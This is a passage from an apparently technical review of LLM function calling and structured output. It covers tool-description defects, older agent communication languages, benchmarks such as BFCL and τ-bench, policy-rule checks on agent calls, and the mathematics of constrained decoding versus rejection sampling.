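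In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) simulated how tools change after deployment by renaming parameters, putting outdated examples in descriptions and adding distractor tools with overlapping descriptions. For Qwen3.5-9B, their main model, the distractors caused most of the damage, while new names or descriptions alone were less harmful.

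I would expect the two results to fit together as follows.

Renaming a parameter can cause a tool to lose most of its calls when an equivalent tool is available, but the model will usually still use a tool with an odd name if no other tool does the job.

Across two benchmarks, the model failed 67 examples that it had solved before the changes, and a validator rejected the faulty call in all but two of them. Showing the model the validator's error messages recovered 52 of the 67, while simply asking again helped very little. However, each benchmark example had only one correct call, so these results are weak evidence about requests like the one for late orders, where every reading passes validation.

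### Signatures and contracts

A function's signature is its name and the types of its inputs and outputs. A tool's JSON schema is roughly the input half of a signature, plus some limits on values. Bertrand Meyer argued in *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) that a caller needs to know more than the signature. His contracts add preconditions, which the caller must make true before the call, and postconditions, which the function must make true by the end if the preconditions held. In Eiffel, the programming language Meyer designed, a programmer can write both next to the function as expressions that the program can test while it runs.

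A contract for `create_meeting` from the calendar example might look like this:

| | `create_meeting` |
|---|---|
| Signature | `attendee` is a string, `start` is a string, `duration_minutes` is 15, 30, 45 or 60 |
| Preconditions | The address book has exactly one entry for `attendee`; `start` is in the future; the slot is free |
| Postconditions | The calendar has one new meeting at that time; the attendee has an invitation; all other meetings are unchanged |

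In a typical tool definition, everything below the first row is either in the description or missing. The model then has to guess, for example, whether the function moves a conflicting meeting or returns an error. Someone has to state the contract before software can enforce any part of it.

Hasan and colleagues examined 856 tools on 103 MCP servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the tool descriptions. The most common defects included unstated limitations, missing guidance on when to use the tool and unexplained parameters, and 56% of the descriptions didn't make the tool's purpose clear. A language model graded the descriptions against a demanding rubric, so the 97.1% figure doesn't mean that nearly all the tools are unusable.

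In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with the code behind them across 10,831 servers, again with the help of a language model. They counted 3,449 cases in which the description gave the wrong meaning for a parameter, 3,093 in which it didn't describe the return value and 773 in which it left out side effects. Wrong parameter meanings are arguably the worst for a model, because it would send the wrong value by following the description.

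Hasan and colleagues give the example of a real tool for historical stock prices. Its description calls for either `period` or "start and end", but never lists start and end as parameters or gives a date format. In their scenario, a user asks what happened to a stock around last March, and the model uses `period` to request several years of prices. The call is valid and the answer may even be right, but the call is slow and expensive. With another version of the tool, which lists `start_date` and `end_date` with their format, the model requests only the dates needed.

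Better tool descriptions help, but not always. When Hasan and colleagues had a model fill in everything missing from the descriptions, the success rate on a benchmark rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the agents took 67% more steps and did worse in about a sixth of cases. Shorter descriptions with only some of the additions often worked equally well, though which additions mattered depended on the model and the task.

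Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of descriptions by giving every tool a random identifier as its name. The model, GPT-4o mini, chose a tool in 17.8% of trials when its description clearly explained what it did and when to use it, and in 6.2% when it didn't. Accurate descriptions also raised the selection rate, by 8.8 percentage points. These figures measure how often the model chose a tool, not whether the choice was right, and a false description could presumably raise the rate too.

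The formal part of a definition can also be wrong. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) reports that some schemas in StableToolBench, a benchmark for tool use, don't match what the real services require. For instance, a schema might list a parameter as optional when the service rejects any call without it. In that work, an agent makes test calls, reads the error messages and corrects the schema. Checking calls against the schema can't reveal such errors, so finding them requires calling the function.

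### Earlier languages that formalised meaning

In the 1990s, researchers tried to formalise more than the shape of a message. They worked on software agents, programs that were supposed to cooperate with other people's programs, and they wanted a common language in which one agent could ask, tell or promise another something. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA. A KQML message about late orders might have looked like this:

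```
(ask-all
  :sender    assistant
  :receiver  order-database
  :language  Prolog
  :ontology  retail-orders
  :content   "late(Order), ordered_in(Order, may_2023)")
```

The first word, the performative, identifies the type of message, here a request for all answers to a question. The `ontology` field names a shared vocabulary that defines terms such as `late`, so the receiver doesn't have to guess whether lateness depends on the shipping date or the delivery date. A function call has no equivalent of the performative or the `ontology` field. The application knows that the message is a request because it arrived as a function call, and an English description replaces the ontology.

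A later language, FIPA-ACL, came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body founded in 1996. Its specification defined performatives in a logic of belief and intention. If agent $i$ informs agent $j$ that $\varphi$ is true, for example, the following must hold beforehand:

$$B_i\,\varphi \;\wedge\; \neg B_i\,(\mathit{Bif}_j\,\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\,\varphi)$$

$B_i\,\varphi$ means that $i$ believes $\varphi$. $\mathit{Bif}_j\,\varphi$ means that $j$ believes either $\varphi$ or its negation, and $\mathit{Uif}_j\,\varphi$ means that $j$ is uncertain but thinks one of them more likely. So the sender $i$ must believe what it tells the receiver $j$, and must not believe that $j$ already has a view on it. The intended effect is $B_j\,\varphi$, meaning that the receiver comes to believe it. This is much like a contract in Meyer's sense, except that its conditions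 concern what the agents believe.

Munindar Singh criticised this approach in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998). He observed that agents from different vendors, and even different research projects, still couldn't talk to each other, and he blamed the emphasis on private mental states. Nobody outside an agent can inspect its beliefs to establish whether it was entitled to send a given message, and a standard is of little use if compliance can't be tested. An agent that trades on its owner's behalf may also have good reasons to withhold some of its beliefs or to be insincere. Singh wanted to define messages by their public consequences instead, above all by the commitments they create. If a seller's agent offers a price, the seller is bound by that offer, whatever the agent believed at the time.

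JSON schemas meet Singh's demand that outsiders can check compliance, but only because they specify much less than the agent languages did. A validator can confirm that `duration_minutes` is 30 without any information about the model that wrote it, but it cannot check whether the call was sincere, whether the user wanted the meeting or what anyone has committed to. The agent languages also required both sides to adopt the same ontology in advance. Developers can get by without that agreement because a language model can usually infer that `to` and `receiver` mean the same thing, though it will occasionally misinterpret a field.

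### When the schema has no place for the right answer

A KQML agent with nothing useful to reply could send `sorry`, and a FIPA-ACL agent could answer any request with `refuse` or `not-understood`. A JSON schema includes such replies only if its developer thinks to add them.

Suppose an application extracts tasks from meeting notes, and the schema requires a due date in date format. If the notes don't include one, the decoder still forces the model to write a date. If the field accepts any string, the model can write "unknown", "n/a" or an empty string, and the program that reads the result has to recognise each of these as a missing date.

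OpenAI avoids the problem in its example of this task by allowing `due_date` and `owner` to be either a string or null. Their descriptions include an instruction to use null if the notes don't specify a value. If the user just hasn't expressed a preference, an optional field is enough. In Anthropic's weather tool, `unit` is optional, and the sample call for San Francisco omits it, so the application can use its default. `order_by` in the orders tool could work the same way.

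Null tells the program that a value is missing but not why. If the address book has two people named Leo, `"attendee": null` gives the application no reason to ask which one the user meant. In ordinary function calling, the model can reply with a question instead of a call. It loses that option if the developer forces it to call a tool, or if every response must match a schema. The developer can restore it by allowing two kinds of object, one for a meeting and one for a question:

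```json
{"result": {"kind": "question", "text": "Do you mean Leo Brandt or Leo Okafor?"}}
```

An agent that must always call a tool can also ask the user a question through a separate tool such as `ask_user`. Either way, the program can recognise the question by its type, and the user can read its content in plain language.

Refusals need a different solution, because a developer who writes a schema for meetings is unlikely to include a refusal field. OpenAI puts a refusal in a separate field of the response, outside the developer's schema, so the model doesn't have to put the refusal text in a field like `attendee`.

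These remedies make the right answer possible, but the model still has to recognise that it lacks a value or that no tool fits. One benchmark that Lee and colleagues used tests whether a model recognises that no tool fits. Llama 3.2 3B had the option to decline throughout, but it passed in only 43.6% of cases with the original tool names, compared with 60.6% with names that suited the model better.

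## How often is a valid call the wrong call?

A validator can count the outputs that break a schema. Counting the outputs that satisfy the schema but are still wrong requires correct answers written in advance and a rule for how closely an output must match them. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with scoring rules, provide both. Failure rates on these benchmarks range from about 5% to over 75%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks and scoring rules.

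### Correct form, wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a JSON schema, and compared each response with a reference answer. In one record, the source text describes the director Hal Ashby as American and Ciro Ippolito as Italian, and the question is whether they have the same nationality. The schema requires a list of directors with their nationalities, a true-or-false field and a string with the reasoning.

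The material came from Wikipedia passages, PDF pages and recorded meetings. The models received all of it as text, so the benchmark doesn't test image or audio understanding. The prompt included the schema, but nothing forced the output to follow it. The main measure, value accuracy, is the share of values in the reference answer that the response reproduces exactly and in the same place. A response that breaks the schema scores zero.

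| Source | Records | Average length | Schema-valid responses, lowest to highest model | Best value accuracy | Best share of responses with every value right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 5,000 | 919 tokens | 86–99.97% | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 53% |
| PDF pages | 209 | 527 tokens | 75–99.5% | 67.2% (Gemma 4 31B) | 13% |
| Meeting transcripts | 115 | 7,373 tokens | 54–99% | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | under 1% |

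GPT-5.4's results on Wikipedia text show the gap between valid and correct output most clearly. Its responses fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, but it got only 82.5% of the values right, and fewer than half of its responses matched the reference in every field.

Some of these mismatches are real errors. In one meeting, the target market is people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35", a mistake that a reader could catch only by checking the transcript. Other mismatches are harmless. One model wrote "First of December" where the reference has "December 1st", and another dropped the prefix "ISBN:" from an otherwise identical number. Exact matching treats all three as equally wrong. It would also compare the reasoning string in the Hal Ashby record word for word, although two careful people are unlikely to phrase an explanation identically.

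The benchmark also compares lists position by position. If a model omits the first of six action items, the other five move up one place and may all count as wrong. This probably lowers scores most on the meeting transcripts, where nearly all the schemas are complex and many values summarise what people said. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 23.7% on the transcripts, but 46% with partial credit for shared words. The lower score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model reports a meeting correctly, though it may be about right for a program that needs the exact string.

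The ranking also deserves some caution. Singh and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever they could, on the grounds that the answer is already in the source. But many of the text questions require combining two passages, so an application that lets the model reason first might do better. Gemini 2.5 Flash helped draft and check the reference answers, which may favour it. The team works for JigsawStack, whose own model, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth overall.

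All 21 models also predate the current generation. Newer models may do better, but value accuracy on text rose only slightly, from 81.1% for GPT-4.1 to 82.5% for GPT-5.4. That could mean models were not improving at this task, or that exact matching caps the score.

### What enforcement repairs

Singh and colleagues also ran a small test in which the provider enforced the schema. It covered three models and the 115 meeting transcripts. Since invalid responses score zero, dividing value accuracy by the share of valid responses gives the accuracy among valid responses, which is in the last column:

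| Model | Schema-valid, without → with enforcement | Value accuracy | Value accuracy among valid responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Enforcement raised the two Gemini models' scores by making responses valid that would otherwise have scored zero. The values in valid responses were about as accurate as before. Oddly, no model reached 100% validity, and GPT-5.4 got worse. The paper doesn't explain this, but its limit of 2,048 output tokens may have cut some answers short.

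A study of much smaller models shows more clearly which errors a constraint can fix. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) ran five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, once without constraints, once with Outlines and once with XGrammar. The content score combines the correctness of extracted values with a simpler check on function calls.

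| Model | Schema-valid, unconstrained | Schema-valid, either engine | Content score, unconstrained | Content score, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The constraint completely fixed one kind of error, in which the model extracted the right value but wrote it in the wrong format. When asked to extract the prices from a receipt, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote them as strings, such as `"4.98"` or `"$4.98"`, where the schema required numbers. When the decoder blocked the quotation mark, both models wrote the correct numbers.

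Another task required two calls, `search_web` and `send_email`. Qwen3-0.6B produced only the search, with or without a constraint. The schema required a list of at least one call, so a list with just the search was valid. A minimum of two would have forced the model to add another call, but a developer would have to know in advance that the request needed two. The same minimum would force an unwanted second call when a user wants only a search.

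Llama-3.2-1B, with XGrammar, produced both calls and got full marks in Chavan's scoring, but the body of its email was an empty numbered list, "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." This passed because the schema accepts any string as a body and the function-call score checks only whether the model chose the right functions and included the required parameters. The design of the task may partly explain the empty list, because the model had to write both calls in one response, before any search had run. If the email was supposed to report the results, there were none to report yet. An ordinary agent would search first, read the results and then write the email.

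The study has only 14 tasks, three of which involve function calls. Each task is worth about seven percentage points, so a score of 78.6% means 11 tasks out of 14. Chavan designed the tasks by hand and, in the main comparison, ran each combination once. Chavan concludes that a gap in meaning persists under constraints and depends on model size. But Qwen3-0.6B's remaining shortfall of 5.7 points, the largest in the XGrammar column, comes entirely from the missing email. The examples are useful for showing what can go wrong, but the percentages are weak evidence of how often it does.

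### Five kinds of wrong call

The missing email and the empty email are different errors, and a developer would need different checks to catch them. It helps to separate five kinds:

| Error | Example | What a schema can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent cancels an order that the customer wanted to exchange | A tool that doesn't exist, but not the wrong choice among real ones |
| Wrong value | The agent books 60 minutes instead of 30 | A wrong type or a value outside the permitted set, but not a plausible wrong value |
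| Missing call | The agent searches but never sends the email | A missing call only if the schema fixes in advance which calls must occur |
| Needless call | The user asks whether Thursday is free and the agent books a meeting | Normally nothing, since the call itself is well formed |
| Breach of a rule stated in prose | The agent cancels a non-refundable ticket | Only rules that the developer can restate as limits on the fields of one call |

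The five kinds of error overlap. For example, cancelling a non-refundable ticket breaks a rule and is also a needless call, because the agent should have refused. Misleading names and descriptions can contribute to any of the five.

### Comparing a call with a reference

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) mainly tests for the first four kinds. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe its best-known method in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. The scorer parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, a representation of code as nested parts, and compares the function name, parameter names and values with those in a reference call. Because the scorer doesn't have to run the functions, the method is practical for thousands of them.

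Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial version of the benchmark for a UK government testing framework, includes a simple example from a category that involves running the functions. The user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The tool takes two integers, `n` for the number of trials and `k` for the number of successes, and a decimal number `p` for the probability. The expected call is:

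```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

The schema would also accept `p=60`, because it sets no maximum. Adding a maximum of 1 would prevent that error. It would accept `n=5, k=20`, which means 20 successes in 5 trials, but a line of ordinary code could reject that. If the model confuses the number of sixes with the number on the die and writes `k=6`, the call specifies a sensible calculation about the die, but not the one the user asked for. Only a comparison with the request or the reference would show that error.

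Other tasks require choosing among several functions, making several calls at once, or making no call because none of the functions is relevant. *Notation Matters* (2026), which used about 2,040 of the benchmark's tasks, reports that some longer conversations also leave out a function or parameter that the request needs. Single-call tasks don't test whether an agent keeps track of earlier steps, so for conversations the benchmark also checks the system's state at the end of each turn, according to the documentation for the evaluation toolkit EvalScope.

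The benchmark has moved steadily from single calls towards longer tasks. According to Salesforce AI Research, which has worked with the Berkeley team on an audio version, the first version introduced syntax-tree scoring, the second added functions and prompts contributed by outside users, and the third added conversations with several steps. The fourth, which added web searches that take several steps of reasoning, dates from July 2025, according to G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's code repository.

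Patil and colleagues found that the best models did very well on single-turn calls but still had difficulty with memory, decisions that depend on earlier results, and long tasks. A high score on isolated calls is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do when it has to make ten of them. *MAVEN* (2026) argues that matching syntax trees may not fully capture whether a call has the right meaning. A reference call also works best for requests with one correct reading, like the one about the die. For the late orders in the previous section, a scorer would first have to decide which date "in May" refers to.

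### Scoring the outcome instead of the call

τ-bench (tau-bench), which the customer-service software company Sierra launched in June 2024, tests whole conversations. A language model plays the customer. The agent can read and change a database through tools, and it has to follow a company policy written in plain English. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025).

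*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the agent passes if the database ends up in the expected state, for example with the right flight changed. The agent can reach that state by different routes. Some tasks also require it to tell the customer something specific. A wrong tool, a wrong value, a missing call or a needless change can each make the final database wrong and so fail the task, but the score alone doesn't show which of them happened.

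When tasks are scored by outcome and the right outcome is no change, an agent can pass by doing nothing. For example, an agent asked to refund a non-refundable ticket should look up the ticket and refuse, but an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the original airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page at Princeton University, also warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous descriptions. Small differences between old airline scores are therefore close to meaningless.

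The second version, τ²-bench, came out in June 2025. It added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, so the agent sometimes has to talk the customer through a step it can't carry out itself. Every task requires either a correct change or a refusal, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026), and the agent must pass checks on both what it says and the database.

The latest version is τ³-bench, which Barres, one of its developers, dates to 18 March 2026. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announces tests of spoken conversations, corrections to the older tasks and a new banking domain. EvalScope reports more than 75 corrections, so scores from before and after them aren't directly comparable.

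*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking domain, where the agent has to find the relevant policies, and some of its tools, in 698 documents. In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a bank card. Given the customer's transaction history, the policy for that card requires the agent to cancel it instead. A call that freezes the card would be wrong, even though it would fit the schema and do what the customer asked.

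The best model at launch, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, completed 25.5% of the 97 banking tasks. Finding the documents is only part of the difficulty, because even when agents received the right documents at the start, the best result was 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5. The tasks need nine or ten tool calls on average, so small error rates add up. An agent that gets each call right 87% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a ten-call task only about a quarter of the time.

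Shi and colleagues also measure whether an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. No model succeeded on all four attempts for more than 13.4% of tasks. If every task had the same 25.5% chance of success on each attempt, an agent would succeed four times in a row on only 0.4% of tasks. So the agents seem to solve a few tasks fairly reliably and fail most of the others.

More recent scores are higher but vary widely by domain. LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, a site that collects benchmark results, lists October 2026 figures that the German company Aleph Alpha reported for its own model, Kolibri-1. The model scored 94.7% on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, 76.7% on airline, 69.9% on retail and 38.1% on τ³-bench's banking tasks. Aleph Alpha ran these tests itself with its own software, so they aren't an independent check. Still, the model failed about one task in twenty in telecom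 and more than three in five in banking, so no single error rate for valid calls could describe both domains.

### Rules that the schema doesn't contain

How many wrong calls could a schema have stopped? Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, offer one of the few direct counts. They translated the parts of τ²-bench's policies that software can check into 45 formal rules and tested every tool call against them before it ran. The agents were five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Across two sets of runs, the rules stopped 1,702 calls, some of them for more than one reason:

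- In 572 cases the agent lacked authority. In 338 of these the customer hadn't confirmed the change, and in 268 the order or booking belonged to someone else.
- In 551 cases the call didn't fit the agent's tool interface. Nearly all of these were telecom agents trying to use tools on the customer's own phone.
- In 411 cases an earlier step was missing, such as verifying the customer's identity or looking up a flight before cancelling it.
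- In 313 cases the policy prohibited the action outright, mostly under the airline's rules on cancellations, changes, bookings and compensation.

Other calls conflicted with the current state of the database, such as an attempt to cancel a flight that had already departed.

A schema could have rejected only the 551 calls that didn't fit the interface. The other 1,151, or 68%, were well formed but still broke a rule. Sankar and colleagues had made two of their rules stricter than the benchmark's policy, and 164 calls broke only those. Excluding them leaves 987 calls, or 58% of the total. These shares come from small models in three domains, and they count a blocked call again each time an agent repeats it. For agents in strict mode, the share that a schema could still catch should be close to zero.

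Most of the 1,151 calls needed information from outside the message. A cancellation request looks the same whether or not the flight has left, and whether or not the customer has agreed to cancel. A developer could add a required field called `customer_confirmed`, but the model would fill it in, and might well write `true` without having obtained confirmation.

Far fewer forbidden calls changed the database. In separate runs without the rules, Sankar and colleagues found at least 33 that did, in 28 conversations. Presumably many of the others only read data or would have failed anyway. A language model that also judged the parts of the policy without a formal rule flagged 9.7% of the conversations. That figure is approximate because the judge was one of the five models tested and also graded its own conversations.

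The benchmark's score depends on the final database and on what the agent tells the customer, so it can miss some of these breaches. If an agent exchanges the right item without asking the customer to confirm, the database is still correct, and the agent would probably pass. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) nonetheless describes the original τ-bench as giving no credit to an agent that violates any policy rule, even if it fulfils the request.

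## Does forcing the form change the answer?

Schema checks miss most wrong calls, and enforcing a schema might also cause some. The argument over this began in August 2024, when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reason worse when they must answer in a fixed format. Five models answered the same problems in free text, in a requested format such as JSON, and in JSON mode. JSON mode did worst in most cases on the reasoning tasks, such as Last Letter, which asks a model to join the last letters of several names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" becomes "NRDN". On classification tasks, such as picking a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases, it did about as well as free text, and sometimes better.

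The paper's own data suggest ordinary causes for some of the worst results. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the `answer` field before the `reason` field in every response. Models generate text in order, so it gave its answer before writing any reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% when the prompt just asked for JSON and 23% when the prompt also specified the fields. But 60% of its JSON responses to these problems failed to parse, so broken JSON may explain more of the drop than bad arithmetic.

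In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from the company that makes Outlines, Kurt objected that the prompts didn't match. One of the JSON-mode prompts told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields. Kurt also criticised the scoring because it relied on a second language model to extract the answers from the responses. On one set of saved responses from Llama 3 8B, measured accuracy was 57% when the second model extracted the answers, 35% with a strict search pattern and 61% with a looser one.

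When Kurt gave Llama 3 8B the same JSON prompt with and without enforcement, it scored 77% on Last Letter with enforcement and 73% without, a difference of about six questions out of 150. The enforced schema also limited the answer to four capital letters, which provided information about the solution as well as the format. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, a developer's blog post, called Kurt's reply very compelling for this model but, as its title indicates, did not consider the question settled.

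Tam and colleagues later added a test of OpenAI's strict schemas with GPT-4o mini. The model scored 91.7% on GSM8K with the schemas and 94.6% in free text. With the schemas, it was also about one point worse at tracking swapped objects, but three points better on Last Letter. All three gaps are smaller than the variation between differently worded free-text prompts.

### What a mask cannot do

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that if nothing else changes, masking can't make a correct answer less likely. The proof takes only a few lines. Let the correct output be the tokens $v_1 v_2 \dots v_n$, which together form $y$, and let $s_t$ be the prompt and the output before step $t$. Without a mask, the model produces $y$ with probability

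$$P(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(v_t \mid s_t).$$

At each step the mask keeps only the allowed tokens $A(s_t)$. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the tokens it keeps. Renormalising divides each remaining probability by $Z_t$, so the model with the mask produces $y$ with probability

$$Q(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(v_t \mid s_t)}{Z_t} = \frac{P(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}.$$

Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so $Q(y) \ge P(y)$ whenever the grammar allows every token of $y$. The two are equal only if the mask removes nothing at any step.

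The effect can be large. With the invented probabilities in the earlier table for a single `value` field, a mask raises the chance that the model writes `{"value":30}` in exactly those tokens from about 1% to 57%.

However, the proof treats every response outside the required format as wrong. In the example, the model without a mask would start with "The" 55% of the time and with "30" another 25%, and many of those responses would have told a human reader the right duration.

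So the result depends on three conditions. The grammar must admit the correct output, the prompt and any earlier reasoning must be the same with and without the mask, and any output the grammar forbids must count as wrong even without the mask. The last condition often fails in practice. Models often wrap JSON in a Markdown code fence, a line of three backticks before and after. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a failure, since neither their prompt nor their schema allows it. But many applications strip the fence and read the JSON. The proof doesn't apply to them, because a mask can remove outputs they would have accepted.

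The proof is about sampling, but many experiments use greedy decoding (temperature 0), in which the decoder always takes the most probable token. If the grammar accepts what the model would have written without the constraint, the most probable token is allowed at every step and stays the most probable after masking, so the output doesn't change.

So if a report finds that enforcement made well-formed answers worse, either something besides the mask changed or the grammar rejected outputs that a validator would accept. A grammar can reject such outputs because JSON Schema ignores the order of fields and the spaces between them, while an engine may fix both. A decoder can also reject valid token sequences if it fails to align tokens with the symbols of the grammar, a problem that *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) studied. For example, it might forbid the token `":` because the token spans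 two symbols, so the model could produce the right text only through tokens it would rarely choose. The paper found that this can lower accuracy significantly.

### Eleven models with matched prompts

Nguyen and colleagues tested the claim on open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten of them solved problems, and the largest only extracted answers from other models' reasoning. In each comparison, the prompt asked for the same format whether or not it was enforced. The team also separated format constraints from validity constraints, which Kurt's test had combined. A format constraint requires a JSON object but allows any string as the answer. A validity constraint also enforces facts about the answer known from the task, for instance that it has exactly four letters.

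The table shows accuracy on Last Letter, in per cent, for half of the models. In the middle column, the model reasons inside a JSON field and then fills in the answer field. In the last column, it reasons in ordinary text and writes only the answer as JSON. The three numbers are the accuracy with no constraint, with the format constraint, and with both constraints.

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
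|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 → 1.8 → 2.0 | 53.6 → 53.6 → 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 → 35.8 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 42.6 → 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 → 75.6 → 79.6 | 72.0 → 72.0 → 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 → 86.7 → 88.9 | 87.6 → 87.6 → 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4 → 92.7 → 93.3 | 93.9 → 94.7 → 95.7 |

The format constraint didn't lower average accuracy for any of the ten models on this task, in either column. Accuracy rose most for models that hadn't followed the requested format, because their answers had been marked wrong regardless of content. The constraint had almost no effect on models that already followed the format, as expected from the argument about greedy decoding.

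The validity constraint had a larger effect because it can correct an answer. In one response, the model listed the last letters as o, y, a and a but gave the answer as "oya". With exactly four letters required, it wrote "oyaa". This is a real gain, but it depends on the developer knowing the answer's length in advance. Few tool arguments have such a predictable property. The developer of a calendar application, for example, can't know how many letters an attendee's name will have.

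Differences between the columns are often much larger than the effect of enforcement. Llama 3 8B scored 2% when it reasoned inside JSON and 71% when it reasoned in ordinary text, with both constraints on both times. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the prompt and the format it requests, not to the mask. They cite *The Format Tax* (2026), by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, in support.

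Kurt reported 77% for Llama 3 8B on Last Letter with all the reasoning inside JSON, 75 points above the enforced JSON result in this table. Kurt's prompt included a worked example in the required format, while the prompts behind the table had none. The setups differ in other ways too, but both enforced a JSON format, so enforcement can hardly explain the gap.

Accuracy can fall when the prompt and the grammar disagree. In one of the team's smaller experiments, four models classified film reviews after a prompt told them to answer "Positive" or "Negative". When the decoder allowed only those two words, accuracy was the same as without a mask, or 0.2 points better. When it allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. Putting the exact schema in the prompt, with the same names and values that the decoder enforces, avoids this mismatch.

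### Where masking distorts the answer

Instead of masking tokens, a system can validate each complete output and retry if it is invalid. If the prompt stays the same, this is rejection sampling, which preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs. Masking doesn't preserve them, because at each step it checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach one.

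Suppose a user asks for a meeting with Leo but doesn't say when. The schema allows the model to return either a meeting, which must have a start time, or a question. The right response is a question. Say the model begins a meeting with probability 0.9 and a question with probability 0.1. After beginning a meeting, it would write "unknown" as the start time in nine cases out of ten, which the schema forbids, and invent a time in the other case. A question is always valid.

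| Outcome | No constraint | Masking | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting with an invented time | 9% | 90% | 47% |
| Question to the user | 10% | 10% | 53% |
| Invalid output | 81% | 0% | 0% |

The mask allows the output to begin with either a meeting or a question, so it doesn't affect the first choice. The model begins with a meeting 90% of the time, and when it would then have written "unknown" for the time, the mask forces it to make one up. Rejection sampling discards most of the attempts that begin with a meeting, so the question becomes the more common result.

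Masking does no harm here by the proof's definition, because the question is as likely as it was without a mask. But it turns 81% of responses from errors that any parser would catch into meetings at invented times. That makes things worse if the application would have handled an invalid response by retrying or asking the user.

The distortion can also help. If the invented time happened to be what the user wanted, masking would be right 90% of the time and rejection sampling 47%.

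*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a second example, adapted from work by Park and colleagues in 2024, in which a model writes five random binary digits. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. The model is equally likely to write any of these 17 valid strings, so each should come up 1 time in 17. With masking, however, 00000 comes up half the time, because half of the outputs start with 0 and the mask then allows only zeros.

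Park and colleagues called the correct version grammar-aligned decoding. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) sets out the quantity it requires. Let $c(s)$ be the probability that the model, continuing freely from $s$, ends up with a valid output. The right probability for the next token is then

$$p(v \mid s, \text{valid}) = \frac{p(v \mid s)\; c(sv)}{\sum_{u \in V} p(u \mid s)\; c(su)}.$$

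In the meeting example, $c$ is 0.1 after the start of a meeting and 1 after the start of a question. Masking amounts to replacing every $c$ above zero with 1.

Nobody can compute $c$ exactly for a real model, because it depends on every possible continuation. Park's method, ASAp, estimates it from repeated samples and improves the estimates as it finds more dead ends. Rejection sampling needs no estimate, but it would take about five attempts per valid output in the meeting example, and a thousand if only one in a thousand outputs satisfied the schema. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from a valid output and revises it repeatedly. According to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), the revisions bring the outputs steadily closer to the right distribution. All of these methods need extra computation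 for each answer, which may make them too slow for applications whose users expect quick responses.

If the model nearly always satisfies the schema anyway, $c$ is close to 1 everywhere and masking distorts very little. The distortion matters most when the schema cannot express the answer the model would otherwise give.

### A constraint tax?

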